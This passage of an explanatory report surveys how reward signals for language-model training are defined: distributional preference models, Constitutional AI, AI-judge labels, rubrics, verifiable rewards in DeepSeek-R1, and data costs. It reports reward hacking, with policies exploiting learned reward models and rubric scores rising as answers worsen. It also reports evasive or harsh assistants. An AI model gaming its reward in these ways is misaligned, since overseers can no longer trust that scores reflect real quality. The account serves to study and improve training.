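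That check requires a record of who made each choice. Of the two datasets in the reliability study, MultiPref identifies its annotators but HelpSteer2 does not. For HelpSteer2, the researchers had to use each annotation's position in the record instead, which they say may make the estimates less precise.

#### Keeping the disagreement in the reward

One reply to the objection is to make the reward model represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores in place of a single number. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. For a pair in which annotators chose $a$ over $b$, the loss is $-\log\Phi(d)$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the gap between the two means divided by their combined spread:

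$$d = \frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}$$

An answer that some people love and others hate gets a wide range of scores, and more data won't narrow it. Another version divides the scale into fixed scores and predicts a probability for each.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The combined data given to the reward model has no label for which criterion applied. The researchers then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into answering harmful requests.

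| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (fixed scores), both combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the predicted range cautiously, since predicting a range did not help by itself. The researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution, so an answer had to look acceptable under both criteria. The method also detected the mixture without anyone pointing it out. The answers' text could explain 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. These tests covered only reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot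 trained with such a reward would behave.

A developer who chooses how to read the distribution of scores is also choosing whose objections count. Training on the low end of the range is a cautious choice that suits harmful content better than the Pell Grant. Most users would score the grant information low, so this training would make the model even more likely to leave it out.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) would avoid the decision by fitting models to individual users. It cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to RLHF, which uses continuous scores, but maintains that no way of combining different people's preferences is neutral between values. Personalisation would suit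 the choice between short and long refund replies, but it fits less well where customers would prefer to hear that every refund request will succeed.

#### Replacing preferences with a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, that these preferences change with context, and that some values can't be traded off on one scale. Human errors are also systematic, as when the framing of a question changes the answer, so treating them as random noise around a true reward misreads the data. Developers also treat annotators' answers to narrow questions, such as which reply is less harmful, as preferences that take everything into account.

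"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. An admissions adviser might be required to tell students about any aid they could be eligible for, so it would keep the Pell Grant information even if four users in five found it irrelevant. For the invoicing company, a standard might require replies to state the refund policy accurately, whether or not the customer likes it.

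A company can apply such a standard by writing it into its annotators' instructions or giving it to an AI judge as written principles. A shared rule removes one source of hidden context because annotators no longer have to rely on their own tastes, though they can still interpret the rule differently. Disagreement may also move to the earlier choice of rule, since customers, employees and regulators who would have voted differently on replies may want different rules, but they would at least be arguing about a sentence everyone can read. Tan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a tested training method.

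## What counts as good when an AI judge or an automatic check gives the score

When an AI judge or an automatic check gives the score, people write the standard once and software applies it to every answer. Both the wording of the standard and the software therefore affect what the policy learns.

### Constitutional training: good is what a model chooses under a written principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out in *Constitutional AI* to train an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains why. Their earlier assistants, trained on human labels, often gave evasive replies because annotators had rewarded evasion. For the new assistant, they replaced all human labels about harm with a constitution of 16 short principles.

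The first stage produces example answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out harmful behaviour. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction asks the model to find anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. The model writes a critique, which mentions the neighbour's privacy and the law.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite. The revised answer advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble.
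4. The model repeats the critique and the rewrite, under a principle drawn at random each time, until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pre-trained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm. But even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms, and large models revised about as well without writing a critique. A critique therefore doesn't reliably explain why an answer changed.

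In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a judge model compares them using a randomly chosen principle. One principle is to choose the answer "that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the preference label. The researchers then train a reward model on these labels and on comparisons in which people judged helpfulness, and continue as in ordinary RLHF.

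#### What the judge's confidence does

With an AI judge, the judge's confidence that one response is better replaces the share of annotators who preferred it in the Bradley–Terry model. A confidence of 55% has the same effect on training as a 55 to 45 vote, although the vote reflects disagreement between people and the confidence reflects one model's uncertainty.

Bai and colleagues found that the judge's probabilities worked much better than labels of 0 and 1. When the judge was asked to reason first, however, its reasoning usually named a winner and pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. The policy then learned to give more extreme responses, so the researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the formula for the best policy, with β at 0.1, a 99% verdict multiplies the reference model's odds by roughly 10²⁰, while a 60% verdict multiplies them by 58.

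#### Results, and a change of instruction

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models rated the constitutional ones as significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels for both harm and helpfulness. But the instructions for judging harmlessness had also changed. The human labels came from an earlier period, when annotators simply chose the less harmful answer. The crowdworkers who judged the finished models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. New human labels collected under that instruction might have narrowed the gap.

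The main argument for a constitution is that people can read and edit it. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels, and Bai and colleagues point out that nobody can summarise the labels' combined effect. When they trained the constitutional model for too long, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and behaviour seemed to improve, though they report this only as an impression. They say they chose the principles ad hoc and recommend that a wider group of stakeholders redevelop them.

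### The same pairs with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison that the constitutional experiments lacked. They took existing datasets of human preferences for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue) and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel the same pairs. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and trained a policy against each. The reward models and policies all started from the smallest PaLM 2 model.

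To label a pair, the researchers gave the judge an instruction, the source text and the two candidates, and asked it to explain which was better. They added the explanation to the prompt and read the judge's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". Because judges can favour an answer for where it appears in the prompt, they repeated the procedure with the candidates swapped, then averaged the results. If the refund steps got 0.8 when shown first and 0.6 when shown second, the label would be 0.7.

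#### Scoring answers without a reward model

A reward model learns from answers that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like the ones the reward model saw. In a variant called direct RLAIF, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and asked the judge to rate every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities:

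$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

If the judge gives a score of 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the result is their weighted average, 7.1. The researchers then rescaled this result to lie between −1 and 1. They used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge to save compute.

#### Results on the three tasks

Human evaluators compared the finished policies on new inputs. The figures are win rates for the first policy in each row.

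| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |
| Direct scoring against SFT | 74% | 66% |

The differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, evaluators marked each answer as harmless or harmful instead of comparing pairs, because many pairs were equally safe. They judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. Here the advantage of AI feedback was significant.

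The policies trained on human feedback and on AI feedback both wrote longer answers than the SFT model, which can sway evaluators, but both still beat it after the researchers corrected for length. On a fourth dataset, neither kind of feedback gave a meaningful improvement after the same correction, and the researchers left that dataset out of the main comparison. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

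Direct scoring gave the strongest evidence that a judge does not need to be larger than the model it trains. On summarisation, the researchers also trained a reward model on labels from the small judge, and people preferred the directly scored policy to the one trained with that reward model 60% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from.

#### How far the judge agreed with people

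With the best instruction, the large judge matched the human label on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues say the 78% compares well with the 73–77% agreement between human annotators. That comparison favours the judge, because the 78% was measured only on summary pairs where the annotator was highly confident.

The judge's harmlessness labels differed from more than a quarter of the human labels, yet people found the policy trained on the judge's labels safer than the one trained on the human labels. Some of the human labels were presumably mistaken or based on a different idea of harm. A company that rejects a judge for disagreeing with its old labels could be rejecting the better source of labels.

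Agreement still depends heavily on the choice of judge and prompt. On summaries, it fell to 73.8% for a medium-sized judge and 62.7% for the smallest, where guessing would give 50%. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instruction lowered the large judge's agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. A policy trained on such labels learns the judge's interpretation of the instruction, including the judge's biases. Lee and colleagues warn that training may amplify those biases and recommend carefully trained human experts for medicine, law and employment.

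### Rubrics: good is meeting a list of criteria

"Which reply is better?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. A rubric makes that decision in advance. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two essential criteria are that the answer applies the right formula and that it recommends about 150 units, well below the 780 that the formula gives. Three important criteria require the steps of the calculation, the patient's data and the reason for correcting only part of the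 deficit. An optional criterion is for explaining what the deficit means, and a "pitfall" criterion covers the danger of overcorrection.

The researchers also tried having the judge read the whole checklist and combine the criteria into one rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall.

#### How much a checklist adds to a single score

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO under different rewards. The best rubric-based reward produced relative gains over a judge's plain 1–10 rating of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

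The HealthBench figure probably overstates the benefit, because the test itself uses rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and the test. GPQA-Diamond has fixed correct answers, so its smaller gain is better evidence that the model improved in general.

Another experiment separates the effect of using a rubric from the effect of knowing the right answer. Some judges saw a reference answer, and some rubrics came from a model that had seen one. The HealthBench scores were as follows.

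| Reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| One score guided by a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a checklist alone added 8.1, and the two together added 12. A company that already has reliable reference answers can therefore expect a smaller gain from rubrics than the headline figure. Human-written rubrics scored 34.8%, slightly below those a model wrote from reference answers.

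*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) kept the judge the same and changed only its instructions. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, scored pairs of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, either as a whole or on each item of a checklist. The higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen answer for DPO.

| Test | Before training | Overall score | Checklist |
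|---|---|---|---|
| InFoBench (detailed instructions) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Using the overall score made the model worse on every test. The researchers also used the checklist to select training data, keeping the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, so better labels may not explain the whole gain. The title is too strong for general requests. Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences, reached 44.8 on AlpacaEval and 55.1 on Arena-Hard when the researchers used it to label the pairs.

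*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains informally why separate criteria help. In an overall comparison, a difference on one criterion counts only in proportion to that criterion's weight, and differences on other criteria can hide it. Suppose two refund replies differ in accuracy by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale and are otherwise equal. A judge asked only about accuracy would choose the more accurate reply 88% of the time. If accuracy makes up a fifth of an overall judgement, the difference shrinks to 0.4 and the judge would choose that reply only 60% of the time.

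#### The sum can reward the wrong answer

When a score is the sum of weighted criteria, an answer can make up for a serious failure by meeting easier criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the bicarbonate question has a total of 5.3 points. An answer that recommends 600 units instead of 150 but meets every other criterion gets 4.3 of those points, a score of 0.81. A short answer that recommends 150 units and explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation, scores 0.49.

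*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same effect in training. After a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, in which physicians set out what mattered most in each case, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers could see the cause in the reward before training. Adding the name of a specific item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

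Their remedy groups the criteria and gives credit for a group only if an answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. With this reward, the rubric score rose to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. In principle, strict grouping makes rewards rarer. If a model meets each of four criteria half the time, independently of the others, it meets all four in one answer out of 16.

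Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers judges that score each criterion between 0 and 1. If meeting one criterion raises the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first adds four times as much to the policy's reward, even when the judge is right about both.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces fixed points with a model from educational testing, which treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of one underlying quality. The average score across four datasets was 1.7 points higher than with standard GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same thing, so it would not suit a rubric in which criteria conflict, such as a friendly tone and an accurate refund policy.

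#### What a rubric leaves out

A policy gets no credit for a quality that nobody listed. In early experiments for the checklist study, models sometimes described the answer instead of writing it, so the researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the reply address the request directly and without padding. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no fixed, finite set of criteria can capture every possible true reward. The survey uses this to argue against single scores, but it also applies to rubrics.

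One response is to keep revising the list of criteria. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to diagnose the policy's answers during training and another to rewrite the criteria. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 22.7 before training to 36.0, compared with 33.0 for the best fixed rubric. The error margins come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't show how much the score would vary if the model were trained again. The definition of a good answer also changes during training, so a person who approved the first rubric may not have seen the last one.

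The judge can still make errors even when the criteria are right. *Autorubric* (2026) notes that people can interpret a rubric reward but cannot verify it deterministically, as they can a program's result. In its small training experiment, perfect scores on 81 test prompts rose from 21 to 30. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, and the model still failed some criteria about content and facts. A developer can measure a judge's errors before training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares candidate judges with the majority vote of a reference panel and counts wrongly passed criteria separately from wrongly failed ones.

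### Verifiable rewards: good is passing the check

For some requests, a program can replace the AI judge, giving a reward of 1 if the answer passes its check and 0 otherwise. The program may run tests, as with the company's discount function, or compare a final answer with a known solution. Gunjal and colleagues describe this kind of check as a rubric with one criterion.

GRPO weights each rollout's update by a number called its advantage. For a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

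$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight repairs to the discount function and two pass. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct repair therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

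| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones have a large effect. When all eight rollouts pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no signal. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a training run in which sparse rewards left only about 6.5% of groups with a meaningful signal. The researchers replaced the sparse rewards with graded ones, partly from a rubric.

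The same formula can exaggerate small differences between graded rewards. If a judge gives seven replies 0.70 and the eighth 0.72, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had passed a test. Dividing by the standard deviation discards how close the scores were, so a small error by the judge can lead to a large update.

#### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the best-known example of this kind of training in January 2025, in its report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The team trained a first version, R1-Zero, with GRPO directly from a pre-trained model, without SFT. The reward had two parts. The model received an accuracy reward for a correct final answer to a mathematics problem, given in a specified format such as a box, or for a program that passed test cases. It received a format reward for placing its reasoning between two markers.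 The team avoided learned reward models at this stage because a policy can exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them takes additional resources.

The model's success rate on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. Neither reward measured readability, so an unreadable solution with the correct boxed answer received the same reward as a clear one.

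The score also did not cover the reasoning. Basic GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so if two mistakes in a calculation cancel out, training makes both more likely, along with the correct result. Similarly, a repair to the discount function that passes the tests but overwrites the customer's saved invoices would get the full reward, because the tests check only the number the function returns.

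### Are verifiable rewards objective?

People, or models that people chose, decide what an automatic check tests. The check can still seem objective because it scores a given answer the same way every time, whoever runs it.

Developers who score answers with an automatic check first choose the problems, leaving out any whose answers a program can't recognise. They also choose the answer format. A model trained with R1-Zero's rewards would fail a problem if it put the right answer outside the required box. When Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on multiple-choice questions, they had GPT-4o look for the answer if their program couldn't find one in the expected format.

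Automatic tests also involve judgement. Suppose an invoice has three lines of €0.97 and a 10% discount. Rounding each discounted line to the nearest cent gives a total of €2.61, while rounding only the total gives €2.62. Both methods are defensible, but an engineer who writes a test for this case has to count one of them as wrong.

An automatic check can also give a high score to a bad reply. In the checklist study, one request was to translate a greeting into Spanish, and a model-written program checked whether the reply was in Spanish. The program gave full marks to a string of fragments from several languages. The AI judge, using the same checklist, gave the string a 0.

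Inadequate tests may be common in training datasets. Nechnech and colleagues tested individual functions as well as whole programs. In each of their three training sets, they found between 1,194 and 1,428 conflicts, where a program passed the dataset's tests but one of its functions failed its own. A model wrote the function tests, and some functions may have failed because those tests checked for more than the program needed. But training worked better when the researchers kept the conflicting labels than when they hid them, which suggests that the function tests detected real faults.

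The best argument for verifiable rewards is that people can inspect and correct them. An engineer who reads the company's two tests can see that a useless repair could pass both, add a third test and run it on every stored repair. Correcting a learned reward is harder. The reward model described in the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun multiplies the language model's internal representation of an answer by learned weights. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, that representation is 4,096 numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them which ones raise the score of, say, confident refund promises. The company would have to collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and test whether the fault was gone.

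DeepSeek trained the final R1 model with both rule-based rewards and reward models. To reduce language mixing, the team added a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. Accuracy fell slightly, but the team kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read. For general requests, where it had no rule to check, the team used reward models trained on preferences. It applied them only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because it had found that longer training against them could lead to reward hacking.

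## Counting the data: how many records each method needs and what they cost

The price of a training record depends mainly on whether a person has to produce it. In 2026, a person's comparison of two answers costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a language model can make the same comparison for less than a cent. A task with automatic tests can cost hundreds of dollars to build, but a developer can train a model on it repeatedly.

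### The price of one record

Few developers publish what they pay, so most of the available figures are estimates, and they come from different years. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) uses a range of $0.50 to $1.00 for human demonstrations, taken from a 2021 paper by Kiela and colleagues about building benchmarks. It also measures the cost of synthetic data, which is data produced by a language model. In February 2025, GPT-4o answered school mathematics problems for $0.0023 each and labelled preferences for $0.0011 each.

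Lee and colleagues estimated that one human comparison costs $0.67. They applied Google Cloud's 2023 rate of about 11 cents per 50 words to the 304 words in an average post and its two summaries. Lambert gives a 2026 range of $1 to more than $10. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated $1.30 by taking what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers, at least $60,000, and dividing it by the number of records in that project's dataset. Those crowdworkers were trying to provoke a model into harmful replies, which is different work from ordinary comparison.

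Automatic checks need tasks, and some tasks need an environment, which is the software the model works in, such as a copy of a website. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and startups that sell them tasks and environments. SemiAnalysis, which covers the AI industry, also gives a price for copied websites.

| Record | Price | Date | What the price covers | Source |
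|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstration | $0.50–$1.00 | 2021 | One written example | Kiela and colleagues, cited by Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Human comparison | $0.67 | 2023 | Reading a post and two summaries, at list price | Lee and colleagues |
| Human comparison | About $1.30 | 2022 | Crowdworkers' pay only | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Human comparison | $1 to over $10 | 2026 | One label | Lambert |
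| AI comparison | $0.06 | 2023 | Two GPT-4 judgements, with the answers swapped | Lee and colleagues |
| AI comparison | Under $0.01 | 2026 | One label | Lambert |
| Synthetic demonstration | $0.0023 | February 2025 | A GPT-4o answer to an existing problem | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Synthetic preference | $0.0011 | February 2025 | A GPT-4o label for an existing problem | Raghavendra and colleagues |
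| Synthetic pair | $0.010 or $0.019 | July 2026 | The prompt, two answers and 32 judgements | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Task with an automatic check | $200–$2,000 | Early 2026 | Instructions and a grader | Barber and Denain |
| Copied website | About $20,000 | By early 2026 | One environment, which can hold many tasks | SemiAnalysis |

These figures don't give a reliable price ratio between demonstrations and comparisons, because the estimates are for different tasks in different years. This is also why writing an answer appears to cost about as much as comparing two, although comparing is usually easier.

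Expert work can cost far more than the table suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that hires specialists to train AI models, lists an average rate of $86 an hour. For AI trainers in general, Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31, compiled from job sites. One dollar pays for just under two minutes of work at $31 an hour, and ten dollars pays for about seven minutes at $86. If an accountant paid $86 an hour needed 20 minutes to write a reply about sales tax on a foreign invoice, the demonstration would cost about $29 before the supplier's margin.

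#### Costs outside the unit price

Lambert describes a data contract worth about $500,000 as a small one. The supplier delivers labels in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early ones while both sides work out the instructions. A buyer who pays $10 a label and discards a fifth of them pays $12.50 for each label it uses.

Preference pairs also go out of date. Lambert reports that they work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer who switches to a different model may have to collect new pairs. Demonstrations and tests don't have this limitation.

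Lambert's account of current practice is consistent with these prices. Developers now use synthetic data for most example answers, because strong models write better ones than most people can at scale. It is less clear whether AI can replace people for labeling preferences. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. They also pay people to write prompts and to work on problems at the limit of what models can do.

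### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same pairs. A company buying data faces a different choice, because one human label costs about as much as a hundred synthetic pairs. Banerjee and colleagues therefore kept spending equal and let the number of records vary.

The researchers trained three open models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Every run used SFT on the chosen answers, then DPO on the complete pairs. An AI judge then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 new prompts, and they averaged the win rates of two runs.

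The human pairs came from existing datasets. For the synthetic pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote a request as a randomly chosen persona, then answered it twice. A 32-billion-parameter judge compared the two answers 32 times in random order, and the majority choice became the label.

Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on synthetic helpfulness data. A typical vote on those pairs matched the majority 92% of the time, so a developer could probably use far fewer votes, although the study didn't test this.

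At these prices, $100 buys 76 human pairs or about 9,800 synthetic pairs for helpfulness. The researchers tested both sources at $100, $200, $300, $400 and $1,000. They tested only human data at $13,000, which buys 10,000 pairs.

#### Results by budget

Synthetic data produced most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance levelled off. The best human dataset, HelpSteer3, barely changed the models' helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

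On summarisation, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first $100 spent. Human data didn't match synthetic data for any model, even at $13,000. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data.

Synthetic data did at least as well as every human source at each budget where the researchers tested both. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that its performance levels off because every pair comes from one small generator and one judge, so each extra pair adds less new information. A stronger generator might raise that limit.

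#### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers reached the same conclusions when they redrew the curves for prices between $1.00 and $1.60 instead of the estimated $1.30. At Lambert's upper figure of $10 per pair, the 10,000 human pairs would have cost $100,000, which would further strengthen the case for starting with synthetic data.

The training settings may have put small human datasets at a disadvantage. Every run made two passes over its data in batches of 16, so 76 pairs gave about 10 updates in each stage and 9,800 pairs gave about 1,200. More passes over the human pairs might have narrowed the gap at low budgets. The human datasets also contained answers from other models or from people, so the results don't show what a company would gain by paying for comparisons of its own model's answers.

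The synthetic conversations had the same format and typical length as Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, which also supplied the test prompts. That resemblance could have helped, but it can't explain the whole result, because human pairs from the Anthropic dataset did worse than HelpSteer3, whose records are much longer and come from elsewhere.

For a 7-billion-parameter model like the invoicing company's, these results are a reason to spend a few hundred dollars on synthetic pairs before paying for any human ones. All the models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters (a technique called LoRA), so the curves may cross at different budgets for larger models.

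#### Mixing the two sources

Splitting the budget between human and synthetic pairs didn't combine the strengths of the two sources. A human pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90% of the budget on human pairs still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair. The researchers therefore tested spending 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs. At 99%, the data contains about 1.3 synthetic pairs for every human pair.

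In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two sources alone. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% for every mixture, lower than with either source alone. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from combining human and AI labels.

These experiments tested only random mixtures in a single training run. A company could instead train on synthetic pairs first and then pay employees to compare answers to the questions the model still handles badly. Banerjee and colleagues suggest studying small amounts of targeted human data in future work.

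#### When more synthetic data does harm

When the synthetic data budget rose to $1,000, Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Unfinished answers also rose in Llama's summaries, from 1.6% to 8.1%, as the win rate fell.

A developer can count unfinished answers on a fixed set of prompts without paying a judge. A sharp rise is a reason to run a full evaluation, but a steady count doesn't prove that further training is safe. The count was uninformative for models trained on human-written summaries, because those summaries often lack a final full stop.

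### Free labels and the people who leave them

The human datasets differed greatly in quality, and the largest, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), was the worst. It has 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, each pair taken from the same post. The preferred comment is the one that was written later but still has a higher score. These preferences come from Reddit users' existing votes, so SHP didn't need hired annotators.

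Models in all three families had lower win rates after training on SHP than before it. Training on HelpSteer3, whose annotators compared an assistant's replies using written guidelines, improved the models steadily as the budget grew. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that training on forum comments makes a model write unlike an assistant.

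They tried to clean the data by using only four question-and-answer forums and keeping one pair per post, with one score more than twice the other. This didn't close the gap, and they conclude that the votes, rather than the topics, are probably the cause. Paying annotators to compare the same comments would test that conclusion, because it would replace the votes without changing the writing style.

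Thumbs-up clicks have the same advantage as Reddit votes. The customer reads the reply anyway, so the company pays only to record and store the click. The replies also come from the company's own model, which avoids the problem of style. But the company doesn't choose which customers click or which replies they judge.

Suppose the help window gives 10,000 replies and 9,000 of them are good. If 1% of the customers with a good reply click thumbs-up and 10% of those with a bad reply click thumbs-down, the log contains 90 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. More than half of the labels are negative, although only a tenth of the replies were bad.

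KTO's weights can correct for unequal numbers of good and bad labels, but they can't supply the opinions of customers who never click. An accountant who uses the software every day may leave dozens of labels, while a new customer who gives up leaves none. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded answers at random in their KTO experiments, so the results don't show what happens when labels are missing for a reason.

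Lambert lists the difference between paid and volunteer annotators as an open question. The company could investigate it cheaply for its own product by having employees label a random sample of 200 replies, including ones that nobody clicked on, and comparing their labels with the click log. If customers approve of replies that employees reject for promising impossible refunds, collecting more clicks won't fix the problem.

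### How few examples can be enough

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and called the result LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment". They argued that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pre-training, so SFT mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small, consistent set of examples should be enough.

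*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) partly supports this argument. It found that improvement from SFT follows a power law in the number of examples, so each further proportional reduction in error requires multiplying the number of examples. For example, if ten times as many examples remove a fifth of a model's errors, 100 errors at 1,000 examples become 80 at 10,000 and 64 at 100,000. The first thousand examples can therefore be very valuable, but adding more still improves the model.

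Developers of general assistants have moved towards much larger datasets. Lambert compares Alpaca, a 2023 dataset with 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens, with Tülu 3, which has about a million examples and 500 million tokens. The number of records is a poor measure of how much text a model learns from. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for reasoning models, has about as many examples as Tülu 3 but around 10 billion tokens, because its answers are much longer.

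#### Selecting from a large set

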